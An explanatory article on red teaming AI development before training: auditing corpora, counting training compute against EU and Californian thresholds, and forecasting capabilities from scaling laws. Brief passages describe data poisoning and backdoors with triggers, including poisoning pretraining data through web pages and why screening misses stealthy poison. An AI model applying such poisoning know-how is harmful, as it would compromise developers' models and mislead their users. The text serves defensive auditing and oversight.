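# Red teaming training data and compute budgets before a model is trained

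## What can be tested before a model is trained

Red teaming means assigning people to look for ways a plan or system could fail or be abused, so that its owners can fix the flaws. In artificial intelligence (AI), the red team usually attacks a finished model, such as the one behind a chatbot. By then the developer has made the most expensive decisions: how much computation to use, what data to train on, and which results from earlier models to rely on. A red team can examine the budget, the data and the earlier results before training starts, when changing the plan costs far less than a second training run.

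### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its predictions depend on its parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes model development in stages. The developer first collects raw data, much of it from the internet, removes duplicates and harmful content, and standardizes the format of the rest. The result is the corpus, and its size is measured in documents or in tokens, the units of text a model processes. A token is on average somewhat shorter than an English word.

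The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token in the corpus from the ones before it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it gives the model its broad knowledge. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

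At release, the developer decides whether to publish the model's weights (its parameters). If the weights stay closed, the model runs on the developer's own servers and customers pay for access. If the developer publishes them, anyone can run the model and train it further. Nobody can recall such an open-weight model, and its safeguards are easier to remove. The release decision belongs in the plan from the beginning because it determines whether safeguards have to withstand only clever questions or hostile retraining as well.

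### Compute, data and thresholds

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications, used to train a model.

Data poisoning means placing material in a training dataset so that the resulting model misbehaves. A backdoor is misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay as the first real-world case of poisoning. After its release in 2016, Tay learned from what Twitter users wrote to it, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day. Attackers can also poison a pretraining corpus through the web pages and public datasets that developers collect.

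Sensitive material is content that a model should not be able to repeat or use: personal data, passwords and other secrets, illegal images, and technical knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. It matters here because neural networks tend to memorise some of their training data.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or policy imposes duties. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a developer must have stronger safeguards or stop. Before training, a developer can check its plan against a compute threshold with arithmetic, but it has to forecast the model's abilities to check the plan against a capability threshold. Compute is easier to check, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which focuses on large pretraining runs, calls pretraining compute "a highly imperfect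 proxy for risk" because danger can also come from post-training or from how people use a model.

### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in "red team" comes from the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there to the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations, where red stood for the Soviet Union. The US military formally used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024).

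Two rather different practices grew out of this. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began having independent evaluators play the attacker against classified computer systems. After intelligence failures in Iraq, the US Army set up a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans.

AI red teaming mostly kept the earlier focus on attack. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described a red team as experts who plan and carry out attacks on their own organisation's systems and practices, and favoured the method for AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise up to that time. By then, the term increasingly meant provoking a model into undesired or incorrect responses, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*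 (Gillespie, Shaw, Gray and colleagues, 2024). That kind of testing requires a model. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) still finds the concept largely tied to its adversarial roots.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that the purpose of red teaming was to criticise a plan while people could still change it, and that testing something already built misses this purpose. They argue that failures can stem from decisions made before any code is written. They want red teaming to span seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. They also recommend a pre-mortem before development begins, in which people imagine that the project has failed and work out why.

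When a project begins, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI at all, what motivates the project, what new problems it might create, and how adversaries might exploit the finished system. The people in charge must also state what they can never allow the system to do. At the data stage, the team examines how data is collected and stored, who can access it, and the record of where each item came from. It checks whether someone could identify people in supposedly anonymous records, whether an attacker could insert malicious samples, whether datasets that look harmless separately become risky when combined, and whether the project depends on a single outside source.

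These are good questions, but some matter more than others for a large training run. A company planning its next flagship model will not spend long on whether it needs AI, but a written list of things the model must never do gives a red team something to test against. The paper lacks evidence that this early work helps. It reports no trial in which an early red team caught a flaw that later testing missed, and it acknowledges that methods from cybersecurity may not carry over to AI. It also doesn't explain how anyone would answer the questions for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

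### Auditing, forecasting and adversarial testing

Before training there is no chatbot to provoke, so "red teaming" here covers three activities, only one of which looks like an attack.

Auditing means checking what already exists against a rule or a claim. An auditor can count the tokens, look for files from a forbidden source, or confirm that the planned filter was the one that ran. Forecasting means using smaller or earlier models to estimate what the planned model will do. These estimates become less accurate the more the planned model differs from the models tested. Adversarial testing of safeguards is the closest of the three to cybersecurity practice. A tester might plant known poison in a copy of the corpus to see whether the screening finds it, or remove a hazardous subject from a small model's training data and then try to teach the model that subject.

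It helps to say whether the team is auditing or forecasting, because a clean audit and a reassuring forecast justify different amounts of confidence. Feffer and colleagues suggest that the team decide in advance what it will examine, at what stage of the life cycle, against which threat, and how it will judge success.

### A planned run of 200 billion parameters

Suppose a developer plans to train a 200-billion-parameter model that uses every parameter for every token, on 20 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. This run is the example from here on.

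*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives an idea of what a red team would have to work with on a real project with unusually full records. It documents six models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and the team released the weights, logs, code and most of the data. The largest model has 375 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. It uses about 23 billion parameters for any one token, so by the same rule of thumb it needed roughly a tenth of the example's compute. The developers tested for ability throughout the project, but their outline of the development cycle puts the safety check last, once the model is otherwise complete.

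### What a red team can examine

| What exists before training | Open to inspection | Open only to forecasting | Known only from the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run plan | Model size, token count, compute, data shares, planned release | Pretraining loss, test scores | Actual abilities, including dangerous ones |
| The corpus and its pipeline | Sources, file fingerprints, samples, filters and their errors on planted cases | Which passages the model will memorise | Whether a backdoor took hold |
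| Earlier and smaller models | Behaviour under attack, strength of safeguards | Whether the same results hold at full size | Abilities that appear only at full size |

The run plan is mostly numbers that are easy to check, but it can change after training starts, so an audit has to continue for as long as the developer keeps changing the data. The K2 Team started its largest run before all of its data pipelines were final, and changed the data mixture after 7.05 trillion tokens. An audit on the first day could not have covered the new mixture, which supplied the other 8.05 trillion tokens, more than half of pretraining. The team then trained the model on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, followed by post-training on examples that included some generated by two newly released outside models.

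Researchers can forecast a model's pretraining loss, its average error in predicting the next token, from the training plan. Individual abilities are harder to forecast. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, attributes this to abrupt transitions during training, which break the kind of extrapolation that works for loss. The K2 records show that loss and ability can be only loosely connected. Four of the models, the largest nearly ten times the size of the smallest, trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and their losses followed almost the same curve once the team scaled each to its final value. But at one check after pretraining, the 3.7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, had dropped about 28 percentage points with no spike in its loss. The score had recovered by the next check.

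A red team can inspect any part of the corpus, but it has time to read almost none of it. The K2 Team labelled 7.75 billion web documents by quality and topic, and reading them at one second each would take about 245 years. Red teams therefore have to rely on random samples and automated searches. Random samples can be surprisingly useful. The K2 Team wrote a small tool that displays random documents and found many faults in its pipelines that way.

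An auditor can also check that the corpus is the one the developer approved. *Think Twice* (2026) records that the developer of the Metis-1.6 models sealed a corpus of about 805 billion tokens in 806 pieces and gave each piece a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. If the hashes still match, the auditor can rule out later tampering, but not poison that was already in the files when the developer sealed them.

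The pipeline is software, so testers can feed it difficult cases and count its mistakes. Some of its limits are already known. The K2 Team searched its data for copies of the test questions it planned to use and removed 88,625 documents, but it acknowledges that the search misses paraphrased or translated questions. A text-matching search for known poison or leaked secrets has the same limitation. Other models generated about 10 trillion tokens of the training data, and the K2 Team left most of that material unverified, without checking the mathematical answers against references or running the code. A red team would also have to examine the models that generated the data.

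Some effects of a corpus can be predicted before the full model is trained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes research from 2023 on predicting whether a model will memorise a specific passage, using smaller models or early checkpoints (saved copies) of the planned run. A miss is worse than a false alarm, because it means training a full model that leaks the passage, while a false alarm wastes only a small trial run. Backdoors are harder to detect in advance. NIST treats screening the training data and inspecting the trained model as separate defences, and reports that screening works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data than when the poison is stealthy. A search that finds nothing makes a backdoor less likely but does not rule it out.

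Earlier and smaller models are the only part of the inventory that a red team can attack in the usual way, but it is hard to extrapolate the results to larger models. The K2 Team compared three candidates to choose its data mixture. When it trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on them, the mixture richest in instruction-style examples had the best average over 13 tests, at 40.5, compared with 36.6 for the one richest in web text. The team then trained 33 small models on each mixture and extrapolated to 31.2 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, a token count about 340 times larger than any in the fitted runs. The extrapolation reversed the order, predicting 57.4 for the web-heavy mixture and 55.1 for the instruction-heavy one.

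The team followed the forecast. The reversal is itself a prediction, so it does not prove that the small runs were misleading, but it is a reason to distrust any safety result that a developer measures on a small model and assumes will hold for a large one. The 13 tests cover subjects such as mathematics, programming and common sense. None measures help with weapons or cyberattacks, so a red team interested in those abilities would have to build a separate forecast.

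## Counting the compute of a planned training run

A developer can calculate a run's compute from the design of the model or from the hardware that will train it. The two calculations use different inputs, so a red team can check one against the other. The red team also has to decide what to include in the total. European and Californian rules differ on this, and including a single item can make the total several times larger.

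### Counting from the model

The total for the example run comes from the formula C = 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. With 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. To predict a token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training software then works backwards from the error to calculate how to adjust each parameter. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the prediction, so about four. Two carry the error back through the model, and two calculate the adjustment. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of extrapolating from small training runs, also uses the estimate that the backward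 pass takes twice as much compute as the prediction.

The formula leaves out the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. That compute grows with the length of the text, but the omission is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the formula with a fuller calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from the fuller calculation. Meta trained that model mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens. A plan built mainly around passages of more than 100,000 tokens needs the fuller calculation.

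Choosing the wrong N causes a much larger error. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, so N should include only the active parameters, those the model uses for a given token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on preparing multilingual training data, follows this convention in its compute estimates for open models. For the largest K2-Horizon model, counting only active parameters gives about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining. Counting all 375 billion parameters would give 3.4 × 10²⁵, sixteen times too much, and would wrongly place the pretraining run above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

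D is also easy to get wrong, because it counts a token each time the model trains on it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) includes a worked example of a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. An auditor who used the size of the corpus as D would undercount the compute by a factor of 164.

### Counting from the hardware

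The other method multiplies the number of chips by the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed achieved in practice. Suppose the example developer has 20,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the chips together perform 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and need 3 million seconds, or about 35 days, to reach 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

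Utilisation is the least certain of these numbers. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. Utilisation falls short of 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. The example run would take 69 days at 20% utilisation and 23 days at 60%.

The auditor also has to know the number format. Chips typically run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so using the 16-bit peak for an 8-bit run would halve the count. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format.

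To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and compute them again during the backward pass. Doing this throughout the model adds roughly another forward pass, which raises the hardware's work from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The Commission does not require developers to count this repeated work, so an estimate based on a utilisation figure that includes it can be a third too high.

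### Checking one count against the other

Suppose the developer declares 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP but has reserved its 20,000 chips for 90 days. At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 2.6 times the declared amount. Broken equipment is unlikely to explain the gap, because Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours during Llama 3's training reduced utilisation by only about 1%. The extra time may be for reinforcement learning, experiments or a second model, or the developer may intend to train on more tokens than the plan lists. The red team should ask which jobs will fill the 55 days left after the declared run.

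The same check reveals a discrepancy in one of the European Commission's examples. For a language model with 1 billion parameters, the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP from 370,000 H100-hours at an assumed utilisation of 50%. By the 6ND formula, a model that small would have to process about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times the largest token count in the other examples. The hardware calculation alone would not reveal this. Either the real utilisation was far below 50% or the hours included other work.

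Some disagreement between the two methods is normal. Erben and colleagues report that, for 23 models with enough published information to try both, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and they cite earlier work that found differences of up to a factor of two. They suggest that a regulator treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold is far too loose for a red team inside the company, which can read the utilisation logs and should ask about a gap of 1.5 times.

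Agreement between the two counts doesn't prove that either is right, since the developer supplies the numbers for both. A cloud company's billing records are a more independent check, though less so if the company and the developer belong to the same corporate group. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies log the chip-hours, purpose, model and data of every workload. An auditor could use such a log to separate the final run from other work on the same chips, which a hardware total doesn't allow.

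The team should repeat the count as the plan becomes more definite. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer has only an approximate parameter count 3 to 12 months before training, and settles the final configuration between a few days and two weeks before the start.

### What belongs in the total

Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including everything that directly updates its parameters. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's law covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

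The table adds one item at a time to the example's 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The sizes are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a large developer.

| Item added | New total, FLOP | European Commission | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning that takes 20% of the final total | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | Counts | Counts |
| Synthetic data: a 200-billion-parameter model generates 100 trillion tokens and the developer keeps 10 trillion | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Counts, with the discarded tokens, unless the data is public | Not mentioned |
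| Distillation: the earlier training of a trillion-parameter teacher on 20 trillion tokens | 1.44 × 10²⁶ | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Abandoned runs that used as much compute as the final one | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | Do not count if only the lessons survive | Not mentioned |
| Later fine-tuning by the same developer on 1.9 trillion tokens | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | Counts | Counts |

Reinforcement learning used to add little to the compute used to train a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. The 2025 study that Heim co-wrote with Erben recommends including post-training by default.

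The 6ND formula can badly undercount the compute used in reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Generating one move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it took about 10¹¹, so counting only the training steps would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used for generation. The Commission's general rule also appears to cover it, although developers may leave out the training of reward models, the separate models that score the attempts. An auditor should ask whether the planned figure includes the compute for generating attempts that the developer will discard.

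Most of the compute used to make synthetic data can go to generating tokens that the developer later discards. A 200-billion-parameter model uses about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP to generate a token, since generation needs only the forward pass. Generating 10 trillion tokens and keeping them all would add 0.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the example, a tenth of the addition in the table. The European Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. Erben and colleagues would exempt all reusable synthetic data, so that companies that make their own aren't at a disadvantage to companies that buy it. The auditor needs to know who generated the data, how much was rejected and whether it is publicly accessible.

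Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, makes the biggest difference in the table. The Commission's exemption covers the teacher's training but does not mention the compute used to run the teacher, which would come to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the example's teacher processed all 20 trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues would count that compute. The Commission does count the compute used to produce reused parameters, so the total also depends on whether the student inherits any of the teacher's parameters or only learns from its outputs.

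The European total excludes the compute of an abandoned run if the researchers only learned from it, but includes it if the developer merges the run's parameters into the final model or starts the final run from them. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) cites research in which training runs other than the final one together account for at least half of a model's environmental footprint. If compute follows the same pattern, the table's assumption that these runs use as much compute as the final run is on the low side.

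Later fine-tuning usually adds little compute, but it can change what a model does. In an example from Erben and colleagues, one round of preference training on the 405-billion-parameter model Tülu took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the original training, and raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that when a different company does the fine-tuning, the Commission tests whether it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the example model, passing that threshold would mean training on about 6.7 trillion more tokens, a very large project for anyone who only wants to adapt it.

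A red team should therefore keep two totals, one that follows the legal definition and one that includes the compute used for the teacher model and the synthetic data, even if the law exempts it. The second total is needed because a model can gain abilities from compute that the legal definition leaves out.

### How accurate the estimates are

The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes to be accurate to within 30%. For the example, that means a range of about 1.7 to 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and well below the Californian one. The margin matters more for a plan of 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which could end up just over the European threshold.

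Outsiders do much worse because they have to guess several inputs and multiply them. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training thousands of public models, reports expected errors of 5% to 15% when it has good compute data. The expected errors rise to 90% to 150% when the researchers have to guess both the compute and the hardware. Some of that error comes from the electricity supply rather than FLOP, but guesses compound in the same way in a compute estimate.

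Estimates of training compute can also all err in the same direction. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, said that people often overestimate the compute used to train the company's models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. McCandlish clarified that this includes post-training and reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

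In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov revised the assumptions behind his estimate that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He had inferred the model's size partly from prices and assumed that the chips ran at 60% to 70% of their peak. His new guesses are about 40% of peak, 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion, and 60 training tokens per parameter instead of 120. The 6ND formula gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old assumptions and 7.3 × 10²⁵, about a quarter as much, with the new ones. Compute falls with the square of model size here because, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a smaller model also trains on fewer tokens. Nesov also notes that McCandlish wrote "most", so Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

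## Forecasting capability from a compute budget

The example run's 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP measures only the amount of arithmetic in training. Researchers estimate the model's possible abilities in three steps, each less reliable than the one before. First they predict its pretraining loss from its size and token count. Then they use the loss to predict its scores on ordinary tests. Finally, they judge from those scores what dangerous abilities it might have.

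### From the budget to the loss

The formula for the loss is a scaling law, an equation that researchers fit to the results of many smaller training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain if the model and its training data were both unlimited. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is from limited data.

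The best-known constants date from 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to plan a larger one called Chinchilla. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the results from a published chart and found that the constants fitted them badly. The original team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. Its paper had also rounded the constants too coarsely. The table applies the unrounded original constants and the corrected ones to the example run.

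| | Original fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Size term at 200 billion parameters | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| Data term at 20 trillion tokens | 0.067 | 0.028 |
| Predicted loss | 1.82 | 1.90 |

The 0.08 difference between the predictions is more than twice the reduction in loss, about 0.03, that the corrected fit predicts from ten times more compute. Both predictions also extrapolate far beyond the 2022 models, which had up to about 16 billion parameters and trained on at most 500 billion tokens. The example exceeds those maximums, with 12 times as many parameters and 40 times as much text.

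How a developer divides the compute budget between model size and data affects the predicted loss much less than the total does. The corrected fit favours about 20 tokens per parameter, while the example uses 100. Using the same compute to train about 450 billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens would lower the predicted loss by only 0.004. The method of counting parameters also seems to matter little. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested three interpretations of the Chinchilla models' sizes and found no meaningful change in the constants.

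A developer today would fit its own constants, because loss depends on the text, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the training methods. The red team should ask how many runs went into the fit and how wide the error bars are. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets how fast a model should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would require more than 600,000 training runs.

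### From the loss to test scores

To forecast a test score, the developer trains a series of small models with the planned recipe, each with more compute than the last, and records each model's loss and score. It then fits one curve from compute to loss and another from loss to score. The second curve is usually S-shaped, because scores cannot fall much below chance or rise above 100%. The developer uses the first curve to predict the loss at the planned budget, then uses the second to predict the score from that loss.

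Forecasting test scores from a compute budget works for some tests and fails for many others. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) analysed existing data on such forecasts and found a close fit to a linear scaling law only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could reverse or reshape the trend. Scores can also jump suddenly, get worse as models grow, or fall and then recover, according to the review in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026).

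The same review describes a more encouraging finding from 2025, that models with the same loss had matching abilities even when they differed in size, architecture or tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. A developer can easily break that condition, as the K2 Team did when it changed its data mixture during pretraining.

Post-training weakens the link further. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists losses and capability scores that Anthropic used to make this point. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

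| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses are almost the same, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses and score 130, 133 and 140.

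Loss can also depart from its past trend. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models in November 2026, in a proposal for common limits on AI development. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. Anyone who had extended the earlier line would have predicted losses far too high for the 2026 models. Some of the change may come from how loss was measured. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, suggests that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer.

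### Forecasting with a capability index

Individual tests are poor material for a long forecast, because models go from failing almost every question to answering nearly all of them within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale. They assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D))

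where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α controls how sharply scores rise and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Since every model and benchmark is on the same scale, the researchers can compare models that never took the same test.

The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The index also predicted a more concrete measure, the time horizon. This is how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), while the typical single benchmark explained 62%.

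A repeat of the forecast using only the data available in September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because of the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Over longer periods the error can be much larger. The research organisation Epoch AI, which publishes a rescaled version of the index, found that growth rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. Extending the old trend for two years would have predicted a gain of about 16 points instead of about 30.

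Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several trend curves on data held out from the fit and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Pretraining loss alone would not have revealed this. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, at 152, but Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between the two.

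A red team could use the index to detect when a forecast is out of date, but it is slow and often wrong. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, the index took two to three months to detect a doubling in the pace of progress, which is longer than the example run would last (about 35 days). It also gave false alarms in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration.

### Forecasts for AI agents

Tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, are more relevant to a security team than exam questions. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared six ways to forecast scores on such tests. Two predicted a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, then used it to predict the score.

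The researchers backtested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. Partly because of the results and partly because the data was available, they chose to predict Elo rating from release date, then benchmark score from Elo rating. An Elo rating is calculated from people's choices between two models' answers, much as a chess rating is calculated from games. Because the method starts from the release date, it doesn't use the compute budget. It forecasts the score of the best model on a given date, so a red team would still have to decide whether its own model will be the best.

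These forecasts for the best agents date from February 2025. A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Low effort means a simple scaffold, and high effort means one that developers have optimised for the task.

| Benchmark | January 2026, low effort | January 2026, high effort | Date of strong performance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 with high effort (October 2025 to September 2027) |
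| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 with high effort (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | No forecast | Expert level, 1.0, in December 2026 with low effort (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The RE-Bench interval spans nearly eight years, so it rules out very little and is too wide for scheduling a safety test. The backtest used none of these three agent benchmarks. Almost all of the data came from models whose gains came mainly from pretraining, and Apollo Research warned that the forecasts might be too low because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning were changing that. Epoch AI found that progress sped up with reasoning models, which makes the warning more plausible.

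Forecasts can also be too high when the real work is messier than the test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) converted index scores into time horizons and compared them with figures OpenAI and Google reported from their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons derived from the index were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

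The evaluation nonprofit METR, which developed the time horizon measure, found a similar divide when it added more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Models kept improving quickly at coding, but when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer. Red teams therefore still have reason to worry about cyberattacks, since it is usually easy to check whether an attack on a test system worked.

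### Why one dangerous skill is harder to predict than an average

An average over many tests hides differences between them. Scores on one test can rise early because a developer trained for it, while scores on another lag because the data contained little on the subject. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a software benchmark than its index score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark involving images. A developer that trains heavily on programming could therefore get the general forecast right and still underestimate the model's hacking ability.

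Hard tests are also a problem because, if every existing model scores close to zero, the small models' scores show no trend to extrapolate. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The same error would make a dangerous skill look further away than it is.

A model can also go quite suddenly from rarely completing a task with many steps to often completing it, even if its success rate on each step improves steadily. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the model has the same independent chance at each. At 80% per step, it completes the attack about 11% of the time. At 90%, it succeeds about 35% of the time, and at 95%, about 60%.

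Forecasting the steps separately is therefore better. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that some developers have begun to break hard tasks into component skills or give partial credit. In the example, a team that measured the steps would have a clear signal at 80% success per step, long before the whole attack worked reliably. The team would still have to guess whether it had picked the right steps.

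### Effective compute

A given amount of compute produces a stronger model each year because training methods improve. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for those improvements, so that runs from different years can be compared. If this year's methods need a sixth as much compute as last year's for the same result, the example's 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is equivalent to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with last year's methods.

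The factor of six is Ho and colleagues' central estimate. They modelled capability as C = k ln F + b, where F is training compute and b represents the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, each trained with a single recipe, and got an average of 0.168. With that value, b rose by about 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

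At that rate, an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP one year needs about 1.7 × 10²⁵ the next. The example run would then be large enough to reach it, with less than a quarter of the original requirement. However, the three Llama generations gave very different values of k, and the full range for the yearly saving is 1 to 50 times, so the requirement after a year could be anywhere from 2 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

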